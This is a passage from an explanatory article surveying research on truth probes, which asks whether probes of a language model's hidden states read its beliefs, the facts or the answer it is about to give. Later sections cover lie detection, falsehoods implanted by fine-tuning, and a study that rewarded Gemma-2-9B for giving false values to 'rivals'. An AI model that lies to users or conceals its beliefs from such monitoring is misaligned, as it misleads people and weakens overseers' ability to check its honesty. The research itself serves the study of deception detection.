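A similar pattern appears with facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that, in small models, a probe's AUC was 0.795 on facts the model often knew and 0.656 on a more ambiguous set of questions. Where the model didn't know the facts, its hidden states for true and false statements overlapped. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, but we would expect these results if a probe can do little without the model's knowledge.

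Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that claims like this could still test a probe's calibration. A model has no reason to favour even over odd, so a probe that reads a reasonable model's beliefs should give each about 50%. The two probabilities should also add up to 1, since the number must be one or the other. If a probe assigns a probability of 98% to the number being even, either it is misreading the model or the model's belief is unreasonable.

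### Probes that can answer "neither"

A probe that must choose between "true" and "false" can't indicate that the model has no belief. Suppose a model has true beliefs on 60 of 100 questions, false beliefs on 10 and no belief on 30. If it answers according to its beliefs and guesses on the other 30, it will get about 75 questions right. So will a probe that reads those beliefs and guesses on the rest, but if the guesses are independent, the two will disagree on about 15 questions. These disagreements would look like the model answering against its beliefs, although it has no beliefs on those questions.

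Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. For the "neither" class, they wrote statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained a separate probe to pick out each class, then combined the three scores into a single set of probabilities.

One study compared a three-way probe with ordinary two-way probes that could abstain when the evidence didn't clearly favour one label. Across 16 models, the two-way probes often still confidently labelled invented statements true or false. The three-way probe did substantially better. A confident label from an ordinary probe is therefore poor evidence that the model has any view about the statement.

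The third label doesn't fully solve the problem, because people still assign it. If a model has never encountered a small French town, a probe that reads beliefs should return "neither" for a statement about where the town is, but the training set labels it "true". The probe may also have learned to recognise strange names instead of a lack of belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that using invented statements as a stand-in for ignorance needs further validation, and suggest statements about events after a model's training as a more natural test.

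"Neither" can also cover very different cases. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about invented names, such as Staakess, from claims about familiar fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home in the cartoon, is in the Pacific Ocean. A model may know a lot about Bikini Bottom, including that it doesn't exist, but it can't know anything about Staakess.

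Dies and colleagues tested how stable 21 models' judgements were. In one test, they retrained the probe with some of the fictional or invented statements labelled "true", then counted how many ordinary truths it no longer classified as true. In the other, they put 100 such statements in the prompt and asked the models about ordinary truths again. Invented statements generally changed more judgements than familiar fiction did. With invented statements in the prompt, models often rejected more than half of the truths they had previously accepted.

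So a model's b can change with the prompt, and a researcher who compares it with a probe's accuracy has to measure both under the same conditions.

### When a perfect score is unsurprising

A perfect score on a short test doesn't always count against a probe, because it may be partly luck. If a model's beliefs are right 97% of the time, a probe that reads them perfectly has about a 5% chance of scoring 100 out of 100.

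The questions may also be so easy that the model has no false beliefs about them, or the prompt may contain the answers. In these cases, both b and a belief reader's score should be close to 1.

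## Whether the missing accuracy is already in the model's output scores

If a model's margins (its score for YES minus its score for NO) already separate true statements from false ones, a probe can be more accurate than the model's answers without finding a hidden belief or doing much computation of its own. The model might just be using the wrong cutoff to turn its scores into answers. For example, a model with margins of 5 and 4 for two true statements and 3 and 2 for two false ones answers YES to all four, because every margin is above zero. Raising the cutoff to 3.5 would make every answer right.

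### Confident answers and unsure probes

By 2023, some researchers had taken the fact that probes were more accurate than models' answers as a sign that models lie. Liu and colleagues tested this by examining how confident the probe and the model each were when they disagreed. They used two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: BoolQ (questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). In their opening example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", while the probe favours "no".

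Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of disagreement between a model and a probe. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They put "deception" in quotation marks because they make no claim about what the models intend.

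GPT-J had the largest gap on CREAK, where its own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe was right 71.0% of the time. CREAK was also the only set with many cases of "deception". But the probe was often confidently wrong there about claims the model got right, which is hard to explain if the probe was reading what the model concealed. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

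Liu and colleagues also averaged the two sets of probabilities, and the mixture was more accurate than the probe in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. On SciQ, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the mixture 90.5%. The model's answers therefore contained information that the probe had missed.

They think the probe did better mainly because it was better calibrated than the model. GPT-J's own probabilities were fairly well calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two datasets.

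Poor calibration can make a model less accurate than a probe that is no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims a 70% probability of being true, but only 40 are true. It answers "true" every time and gets 40 right. A probe that gives each claim a 40% probability answers "false" every time and gets 60 right. The probe is 20 points more accurate, but neither set of probabilities distinguishes the true claims from the false ones.

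### Training the model as well as the probe

The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the model answered without seeing any. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, training the model itself further on questions with correct answers, and compared its answers with a probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 6.9% higher than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0% higher on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7% ahead on BoolQ.

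So on two of the three sets, a trained answerer beat the trained probe. Much of the apparent difference between the model's inner states and its words may have come from comparing a trained classifier with an untrained one. The wording of the questions may have mattered too. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each experiment and think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK.

Fine-tuning makes the comparison between a probe and the model's answers fairer, but it doesn't necessarily reveal what the model believed beforehand. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model then ranked new articles from the same source almost perfectly. But on short chat messages its AUC was only about 0.34, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round, because the signs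 of AI authorship in news were misleading in chats. The training had taught the model which signs to use, much as labels teach a probe.

### A model that says YES 1,200 times

Villuri and colleagues designed a test to follow the verdict from the hidden states to the answer. They used 30 logical proofs, each written out in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 sets of premises. For each set, they asked whether a valid conclusion followed, and then whether an invalid one did. They made each invalid conclusion by changing one thing in the valid one, usually by adding or removing a "not". They trained each probe on 29 of the proofs and tested it on the thirtieth, so its success couldn't depend on having been trained on the same proof.

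Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was the one that answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Its margins were all positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But they were usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Most of the information that the probe found was therefore in the model's output scores, but it didn't change any of the answers.

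The researchers then raised the model's cut-off for answering YES from a margin of 0 to about 2.93, and changed nothing else. They chose this cut-off on 29 proofs and tested it on the thirtieth, as they had with the probe. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The probe was right 89.8% of the time, so the new cut-off recovered 31.0 points of the probe's 39.8-point advantage, or about 78%.

A single cut-off can't contain the answers to hundreds of logic questions, so the ranking must come from the model. The researchers got the same 81.0% without labels by placing the cut-off at the median margin, which only requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

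The model could also make the correction itself. When the prompt included four worked examples, the model answered 81.4% of the questions correctly. Its average margin moved almost exactly to zero, while the order of the margins stayed largely the same. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 90.2%, about the same as the probe's.

Larger models needed less help:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
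|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when writing freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin (from unrounded figures) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one when it wrote freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, not because it was worse at logic. If those responses were counted as wrong, a probe would appear about ten points more accurate than the model, mostly because of formatting.

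The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES almost every time even before its developers trained it as an assistant, so the bad cut-off doesn't seem to be a side effect of teaching the model to please people. The cut-off also depends heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking changed much less.

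Larger and newer models also have such leanings, though not always towards YES. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in English, models including GPT-4o gave 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to "no" when they chose between yes and no than when they chose between neutral options A and B. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme leanings in current reasoning models, some towards yes and others towards no.

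### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between margin and probe to diagnose models whose answers are no better than chance. If the margin ranks the questions well, they call the problem miscalibration, because a new cut-off will repair the answers. If the probe does well but the margin doesn't, they call it concealment. The hidden states then contain the verdict, but the weights that produce the output scores don't carry it into those scores. If neither does well, they call it absence, and no cut-off or linear probe will help.

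Their test with the ant on a grid shows that the diagnosis isn't always miscalibration. On long paths, where neither the probe nor the margin did much better than chance, the diagnosis was absence. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin had less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. The model seems to have done part of the calculation on these shorter paths, but much of what the probe could extract never reached the output scores. As with the sums that Sun and colleagues studied, the probe may have refined a partial result.

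A bad cut-off also can't explain a reversed ranking, one with an AUC below 0.5, because moving the cut-off doesn't change the order of the margins. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked for arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but with the letters reversed.

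Laubrock found reversed rankings with ordinary words. He asked six models that had not yet had assistant training whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true or false. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six models, as did the output scores of two. But the published figures imply an AUC of only about 0.71 for OLMo 2's output scores and about 0.27 for Apertus's. Both models answered "False" almost every time, so a researcher who saw only their answers might have attributed the errors to a badly placed cut-off. A better cut-off would have made OLMo 2 somewhat more accurate but would not have helped Apertus.

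Fine-tuning on example dialogues fixed the problem in both models. To find out where the fix took effect, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the original ones, halfway through the network and only at the positions after the statement. The original models then ranked the statements as well as the fine-tuned ones, even though their own upper layers did the remaining processing. Those layers could evidently use the verdict when it arrived in the right form, so the problem in these two models arose well before the last step.

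*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar gap on a more natural task, detecting claims in a generated text that its source didn't support. When the source was structured data, a 3-billion-parameter model used as a judge had an AUC of 0.421 and almost never answered Yes. Probes on models of that size and larger had AUCs of 0.861 to 0.880.

### Beyond small models and logic puzzles

Villuri and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, on synthetic questions in English, and didn't intervene on the hidden states to show that the cut-off works as they describe. Their finding that the probe's lead almost disappears in larger models may therefore not hold elsewhere.

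For statements about varied facts, the models' output scores are nearly as accurate as probes. Judging from Laubrock's figures for six models with assistant training, probes beat the output scores by 0.02 to 0.07 AUC. These statements contained no negations, so the models only had to know the fact.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The models wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct, and automatic tests supplied the true answer. On a set of programming puzzles, the probability of YES had an AUC of 0.815 for Qwen and 0.723 for gpt-oss, while probes reached 0.844 and 0.793.

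The researchers then trained probes on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on programs in another, such as Java:

| | Output score | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same language | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.119 |
| Qwen, new language | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.035 |
| gpt-oss, same language | 0.696 | 0.859 | 0.163 |
| gpt-oss, new language | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.002 |

The output scores hardly changed, because nobody had fitted them to a particular language. Most of the probes' lead disappeared. If that lead had come from a general verdict that the models failed to express, more of it should have remained when the language changed. It seems more likely to have come from something the probes learned about programs in the training language.

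The choice of output score matters as well. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Probes detected the errors with an AUC above 0.98, while the reported measures of uncertainty in the model's output reached 0.70 at most. Those measures capture how unsure the model is about its next words, and a model can continue fluently from a mistake. They don't show how it would score YES and NO if asked whether the working contained an error, so the gap may overstate how much knowledge is missing from the model's output scores.

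Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, prefer a different explanation. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Where the model did much worse than the first probe, the two probes relied on different directions in the hidden states. Shifting the hidden states to make the two probes agree raised the model's accuracy.

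The size of the gap depended on the subject. On most knowledge tests, the accuracy of the probe for the right option was within half a point of the model's. The probe was more accurate by about 20 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and by 29 points for a Llama model on questions about age stereotypes.

Some of the gap on stereotypes could still come from a bad cut-off. The correct answer to about half of those questions is "undetermined", but on the two sets that Park and colleagues used, Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51%. Adding a fixed amount to the score for "undetermined" might recover part of the gap without realigning anything. Unless researchers test this simple correction first, it is hard to tell whether the gap comes from a different direction in the hidden states or from a biased output score.

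### When the answer gives itself away

These comparisons are easiest when the model can only choose between fixed answers. For models that wrote out their own conclusions, Villuri and colleagues compared probes with ten text features, including length and completeness. With careful marking, these features predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness on new tasks with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The text features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is visible in the text.

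The rough rule for marking answers, which looked for matching keywords, counted 15.7% of them as correct, while two AI judges accepted only 5.5%. The rule partly measured what an answer looked like, so a probe that picked up appearance could seem to predict correctness. Even before the model had written anything, four simple measures of a question's difficulty predicted success on new tasks better than any probe did.

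*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same weakness in methods for detecting false statements by models. Simple rules based on answer length rivalled much more sophisticated detectors. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a separate language model that read only text predicted whether an answer would be correct about as well as a probe did, with an AUC of 0.770 against 0.758. A probe's success is weak evidence of hidden knowledge if a reader of the text could do equally well, though these results don't rule out such knowledge.

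### Whether a bad cut-off can hide a belief

An examiner might give every essay a mark between 70 and 90 when the pass mark is 50. If her marks put the essays in a sensible order, a colleague could use them to pick out the weak ones. We would say that she thinks some essays are better than others, but it would be odd to say that she secretly believes half of them should fail. Similarly, the model that always answers YES produced the ranking, but the researchers chose the new cut-off, and they knew that half the conclusions were invalid.

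The case for belief is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the model started to answer NO by itself once the prompt included four worked examples. Its margins, which had made no difference to its answers under the original prompt, now affected them. A belief doesn't have to affect everything its holder says.

But the smallest model's margins also failed a test that a belief should pass. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, which reversed every right answer, accuracy fell to 38%. The model answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were about invalid conclusions, for which the right answer was now YES. Someone who thinks a conclusion doesn't follow will agree when told that it doesn't. This model seems to have favored the word NO when a conclusion looked wrong, whatever the question was.

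Larger models can also give answers that don't reflect a consistent judgment. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes models that answer yes both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it. A high score for YES can therefore reflect acceptance of a claim, a preference for the word, or the position of the option in the prompt. The margin between the YES and NO scores is better evidence of belief if it reverses when the question is reversed, which researchers can check without a probe.

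Supporters of hidden knowledge can credit the model with most of the probe's extra accuracy on the logic questions, since the model's output scores contain the ranking. They should accept that this knowledge is hidden only from people who see only the chosen word. They can also point out that a bad cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because their measure depends only on the order of the answers to each question.

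A single cut-off on the model's output scores recovered 31 points of the missing accuracy, so those points can't be attributed to the probe. There is a stronger case for attributing the remaining nine points to it, and the results on code support that case, because the probes lost most of their lead in a new programming language.

On the truth view, the corrected answers are probably the best available estimate of what the smallest model believes, if it believes anything about these proofs. They are right 81.0% of the time, so a probe that is right 89.8% of the time is about nine points too accurate to be reading those beliefs. The estimate also creates a problem for lie detection. With the cut-off at the median, the corrected answer is NO for half the questions. A lie detector that compared the corrected answers with the model's actual answers would raise 600 alarms, all because the model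 tends to say YES.

The 4-billion-parameter model is better evidence for the truth view, because its cut-off was already about right. It answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe was right on 95.0% of all 1,200 questions, so it must also have contradicted about 30 of the model's correct answers. If the model believed its answers, the probe was wrong about its beliefs more than 80 times.

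## What the probe says when the model is confidently wrong

If Villuri and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model believed its wrong answers, the probe misread a belief each time it corrected an answer. If the model was unsure, the probe may only have picked up the answer the model was leaning towards. To find out which, we need cases where we know the model believes something false.

When a model is confidently wrong, a probe that reads its beliefs should match the model's answer, while one that detects truth should match the facts. These cases apply the requirement that beliefs must be able to misrepresent the world. Researchers have to count them separately, because a probe's overall accuracy doesn't show what it outputs on them.

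The hard part is establishing what the model believes without relying on the probe. To do this, researchers have asked models to review their own answers, looked for wrong answers that models repeat every time, and trained models on selected falsehoods.

### Right answers that the model rejects

Lu asked four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to review their own work. The models answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film character, eight times each. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, picked one right and one wrong answer at random, and asked the model about each: "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" A question stayed in the study only if the model was fairly sure both times, giving Yes a probability of at least 70% or at most 30%. This produced four groups of answers:

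| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

In one group C example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives an 86% probability that this is correct.

Groups B and C are the cases where correctness and the model's own judgement conflict. A probe that detects correctness should score B answers above C answers, and one that reads the model's judgement should do the reverse. Lu measured how often a C answer outscored a B answer, so an AUC of 0 would fit correctness perfectly and an AUC of 1 would fit the model's judgement.

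The probes used the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. Lu first took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, as Marks and Tegmark had done for true and false statements. The result is a direction, a list of weights like those of a linear probe. The labels recorded only whether each answer was correct. Lu fitted each direction on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, it tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

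A direction fitted to correctness can track endorsement instead, because the two usually go together. On the film questions, for example, OLMo-3-7B endorsed 74% of its right answers and 23% of its wrong ones. A direction that tracked only endorsement would therefore fit the correctness labels fairly well.

To separate the two, Lu built one direction for each. With each letter standing for a group's average hidden state, they are:

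judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The first compares endorsed answers with rejected ones that are equally correct. The second compares right answers with wrong ones that the model judged the same way. Here are the results for the conflict cases in the new subject, with the earlier direction in the first column of figures:

| Model and test | Correctness labels only: C above B | Judgement direction: C above B | Correctness direction: B above C |
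|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths to films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films to maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths to films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films to maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths to films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, films to maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B, maths to films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
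| OLMo-3-7B, films to maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction worked in the new subject every time, with AUCs of 0.572 to 0.928, but the correctness direction always failed, with AUCs of 0.167 to 0.441. Because these are below 0.5, the correctness direction also tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers higher, although Lu had built it to leave judgement out. Perhaps the models endorsed their right answers more firmly than their wrong ones, in which case the difference between A and C would still contain some judgement.

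Both patterns held when Lu tested the directions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on TruthfulQA. Even when tested on the subject it came from, the correctness direction ranked the conflict cases properly only for Llama on maths, where its AUC was 0.693.

### What an endorsement is worth

These directions track the model's answer even when it is wrong, as a probe that reads beliefs should. But the model's endorsement of an answer may not be a belief. Lu points out that it could reflect familiarity, fluency or a habit of responding in a certain way, and that the study can't separate commitment to an answer from a real check of its correctness.

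Lu's counts support this caution. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed both its right answer and its wrong answer on 1,656 of 2,307 maths questions (72%). It seems to have accepted whatever solution it was shown. Llama rejected both answers on 63% of the film questions. The clearest sign of a false belief would be endorsing the wrong answer and rejecting the right one, which no model did on more than 5% of the questions in either subject.

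So most of group C comes from questions where the model endorsed both answers, and most of group B from questions where it rejected both. A direction could rank C above B just by detecting which questions were familiar to the model. Lu checked for this by comparing answers to the same question. The model's judgement still had a larger estimated effect on the correctness direction's scores (0.35–0.69 on a standardised scale) than whether the answer was right (0.10–0.23). The effect of correctness was small but positive in all eight tests, so the direction carried some information about truth beyond the model's judgement.

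Lu used only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident judgements, so the study doesn't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. Lu tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. The directions were simple differences between averages, so a more flexible probe, or one trained for a particular task, might match the truth more closely.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

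A wrong answer is more likely to reflect a false belief if the model gives it in every attempt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. As models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer on a set of science questions, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

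The researchers then tested how well various methods could tell each kind of error from right answers. They used four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia. The AUCs covered these ranges:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), the model's own check | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Variation between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
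| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Measuring variation among a model's answers fails on self-consistent errors because the model repeats the same wrong answer. The probes held up best, but their scores still fell by 0.06 to 0.18 in every comparison.

If a model believed its self-consistent errors as firmly as its right answers, a probe that read beliefs perfectly would score both alike and have an AUC of 0.5, while one that detected truth perfectly would still have an AUC of 1. The probes' AUCs fell towards 0.5 but remained well above it, so their scores partly reflected what the model believed and partly what was true.

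Some of the correction may reflect the model's own doubt. Tan and colleagues sampled at a setting that favours likely answers. If a one-word answer normally has a probability of 80% and its only rival has 20%, their setting raises the first answer's probability to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, and all 15 samples will agree about 40% of the time. A model can therefore pass the self-consistency test even if it normally gives another answer a 20% probability. The models' own checks also picked out some of these errors, with AUCs of up to 0.75.

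The labels are another possible source. The researchers trained these probes on self-consistent errors marked as wrong, so the probes could have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. That would explain why the probes did worse when trained on the other question set.

Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with the original probe's. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same question set and by 0.05 to 0.10 for probes trained on other sets. It works because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

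The second model doesn't have to be larger. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUC of 0.825, and a probe on the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.813. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best combination did not use the original model's hidden states. If a probe on another model can detect errors about as well, the original probe's success is weak evidence that its model knew its answers were wrong. Ashuach and colleagues found much the same for predictions of success.

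*Not One Belief* trained a probe on whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, froze the weights, and then had a user ask the model to answer again. On 80 trivia questions where the second answer was still wrong, the probe's score rose on 79. A truth detector would not be expected to score these wrong answers higher. The score also rose when the model switched to a right answer, so the study concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps. The result held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions the probe was not trained on, and data from Llama-3-8B supported it, but it did not hold up for four other models.

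### Training a falsehood into a model

Researchers can train false beliefs into a model instead of guessing which ones it has. *Telling FIBS* (2026) accepts training as evidence that a model believes a claim if the model predicts a set of texts well and could do so only by taking the claim to be true. The second condition is hard to meet because a model might learn to imitate texts that assert a claim without believing the claim.

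Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models accept false claims they are trained on. They had a language model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The claims included that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

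The trained models behaved as if they believed most of the 24 claims. They used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They mostly kept to their claims even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should say what they really believed. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

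The researchers trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements about unrelated general knowledge. They gave the probes pairs of statements, one with the implanted claim and one with the real fact. For most claims, the probes tended to classify the falsehood as true and the fact as false. The main exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, which the models also held least firmly. Slocum and colleagues write in their summary that high error rates on this test suggest that the model genuinely believes the claims.

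These errors are some of the best evidence that truth probes can read beliefs. The probes were trained only on correct labels, yet their outputs changed when the model changed and the facts did not.

*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a small study of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, found changes in the same direction. After the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, the probe's probability for the claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94. For false instructions about baking cakes, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.47. Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the probe's average probabilities for unrelated truths and falsehoods, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. But training on ordinary maths reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75, so falsehoods may not be the only cause.

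### Claims that the model only goes along with

Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the false claim in the prompt, without any training. The models again used it in their work, but often dropped it when challenged. The ordinary truth probes still tended to label the falsehood true and the real fact false. A probe can therefore label a falsehood true when the model accepts it only for the length of a conversation, and perhaps only as a pretence.

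Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a method that needs no truth labels. A Jacobian lens translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely later on. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in this translation while Qwen3-8B processed text that relied on a false claim. These words appeared often when the claim was only in the prompt, but about as rarely as for true facts when they had trained the model on documents asserting the claim. The words still appeared when a model trained on one false claim processed text that relied on a different one.

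This supports the view that the training changed what the models believed, and it suggests that ordinary truth probes miss a difference between believing a claim and going along with it. However, the comparison is between different models and prompts. In the main test, the model that rejected the claim also had to process text written by another model, because it wouldn't have written that text itself. Sutradhar and Roger found similar results when they looked only at how the models processed the prompt.

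Two models can also give the same false answer for different reasons. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts about recent events. Before this training, the model preferred the true versions. To write one set of training examples, they told a model to give the false version and never admit that it was false. To write the other, they told it that the false version was true and described a world in which it had happened. They removed these instructions from the examples before training.

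The trained models asserted the false version either way. A truth probe still scored the real fact higher in some of the models from the first group, but scored the false version higher in most of those from the second. The probe's scores therefore reflected more than the answer the model would give. In the first group, the more strongly the scores favoured the real fact, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two question sets. These correlations rest on only 12 facts, one of which didn't fit the pattern well.

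Other results from the same study are harder to interpret. When the researchers trained the model on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, it gave wrong answers to new questions, and the probe became worse at telling these from right answers. Yet on multiple-choice questions, the model still gave the right answer a higher probability. The multiple-choice results suggest that the model kept its old beliefs, but the probe's results suggest that it was losing them.

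### Teaching a probe to spot implanted beliefs

In another test, Slocum and colleagues included false beliefs in the probes' training examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects on which they hadn't trained it. They then fitted each probe with correct labels on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the false claims as false, missing only the most plausible ones, including all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended.

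Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe may be able to distinguish a claim even when the model doesn't disbelieve it, so the probe's result doesn't necessarily mean that the model had known the truth all along. One probe they examined relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probe used this.

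The argument from the model's mistakes predicted this result. The probes trained on simple facts had reported most of the implanted claims as true, but once the training set included implanted falsehoods labelled "false", the probes found some way to fit the labels. (The two kinds of probe were trained on models of different sizes, so the comparison isn't exact.)

### When the labels fit two readings

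Probes trained on simple facts could have given either result. Jayabahu (2026) uses a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* to show why. The prompt gives the model a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then says they are an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it gave rivals the false value every time.

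Suppose we train a probe only on conversations with allies. In every example, the true value is also the answer that the model is supposed to give. A probe trained to detect the truth and a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer would have the same inputs and the same labels, so they would be the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, and therefore:

AUC for the truth = 1 − AUC for the prescribed answer

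For Gemma, the probe's AUC for the truth was 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked the values almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so someone who took the first probe for a truth probe would be wrong to conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The labels don't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer either. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value whatever the truth was, and probes trained on their conversations with allies ranked the true values well, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Two probes on a Llama model were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies under the same prompt, but on the conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

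The perfect scores are weak evidence about belief, because the prompt states the answer and the probe may just be reading a copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many training examples. Jayabahu tried a harder version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe on a Gemma model then did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, so it wasn't just reading an answer copied from the prompt. However, no model in this version deceived rivals reliably.

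The same argument applies to truth and belief when a model is right about every statement in a probe's training set. Adding more statements of the same kind won't show whether the probe has learned truth or belief, however accurate it becomes.

Jayabahu's game adds another possibility, which is that a probe reads the answer the model is about to give. Sincere mistakes can't rule this out, because the model's answer and its belief agree. Lies can, because they differ. For the statement "Bats are blind", the three kinds of reader should return:

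| | Truth detector | Belief reader | Answer reader |
|---|---|---|---|
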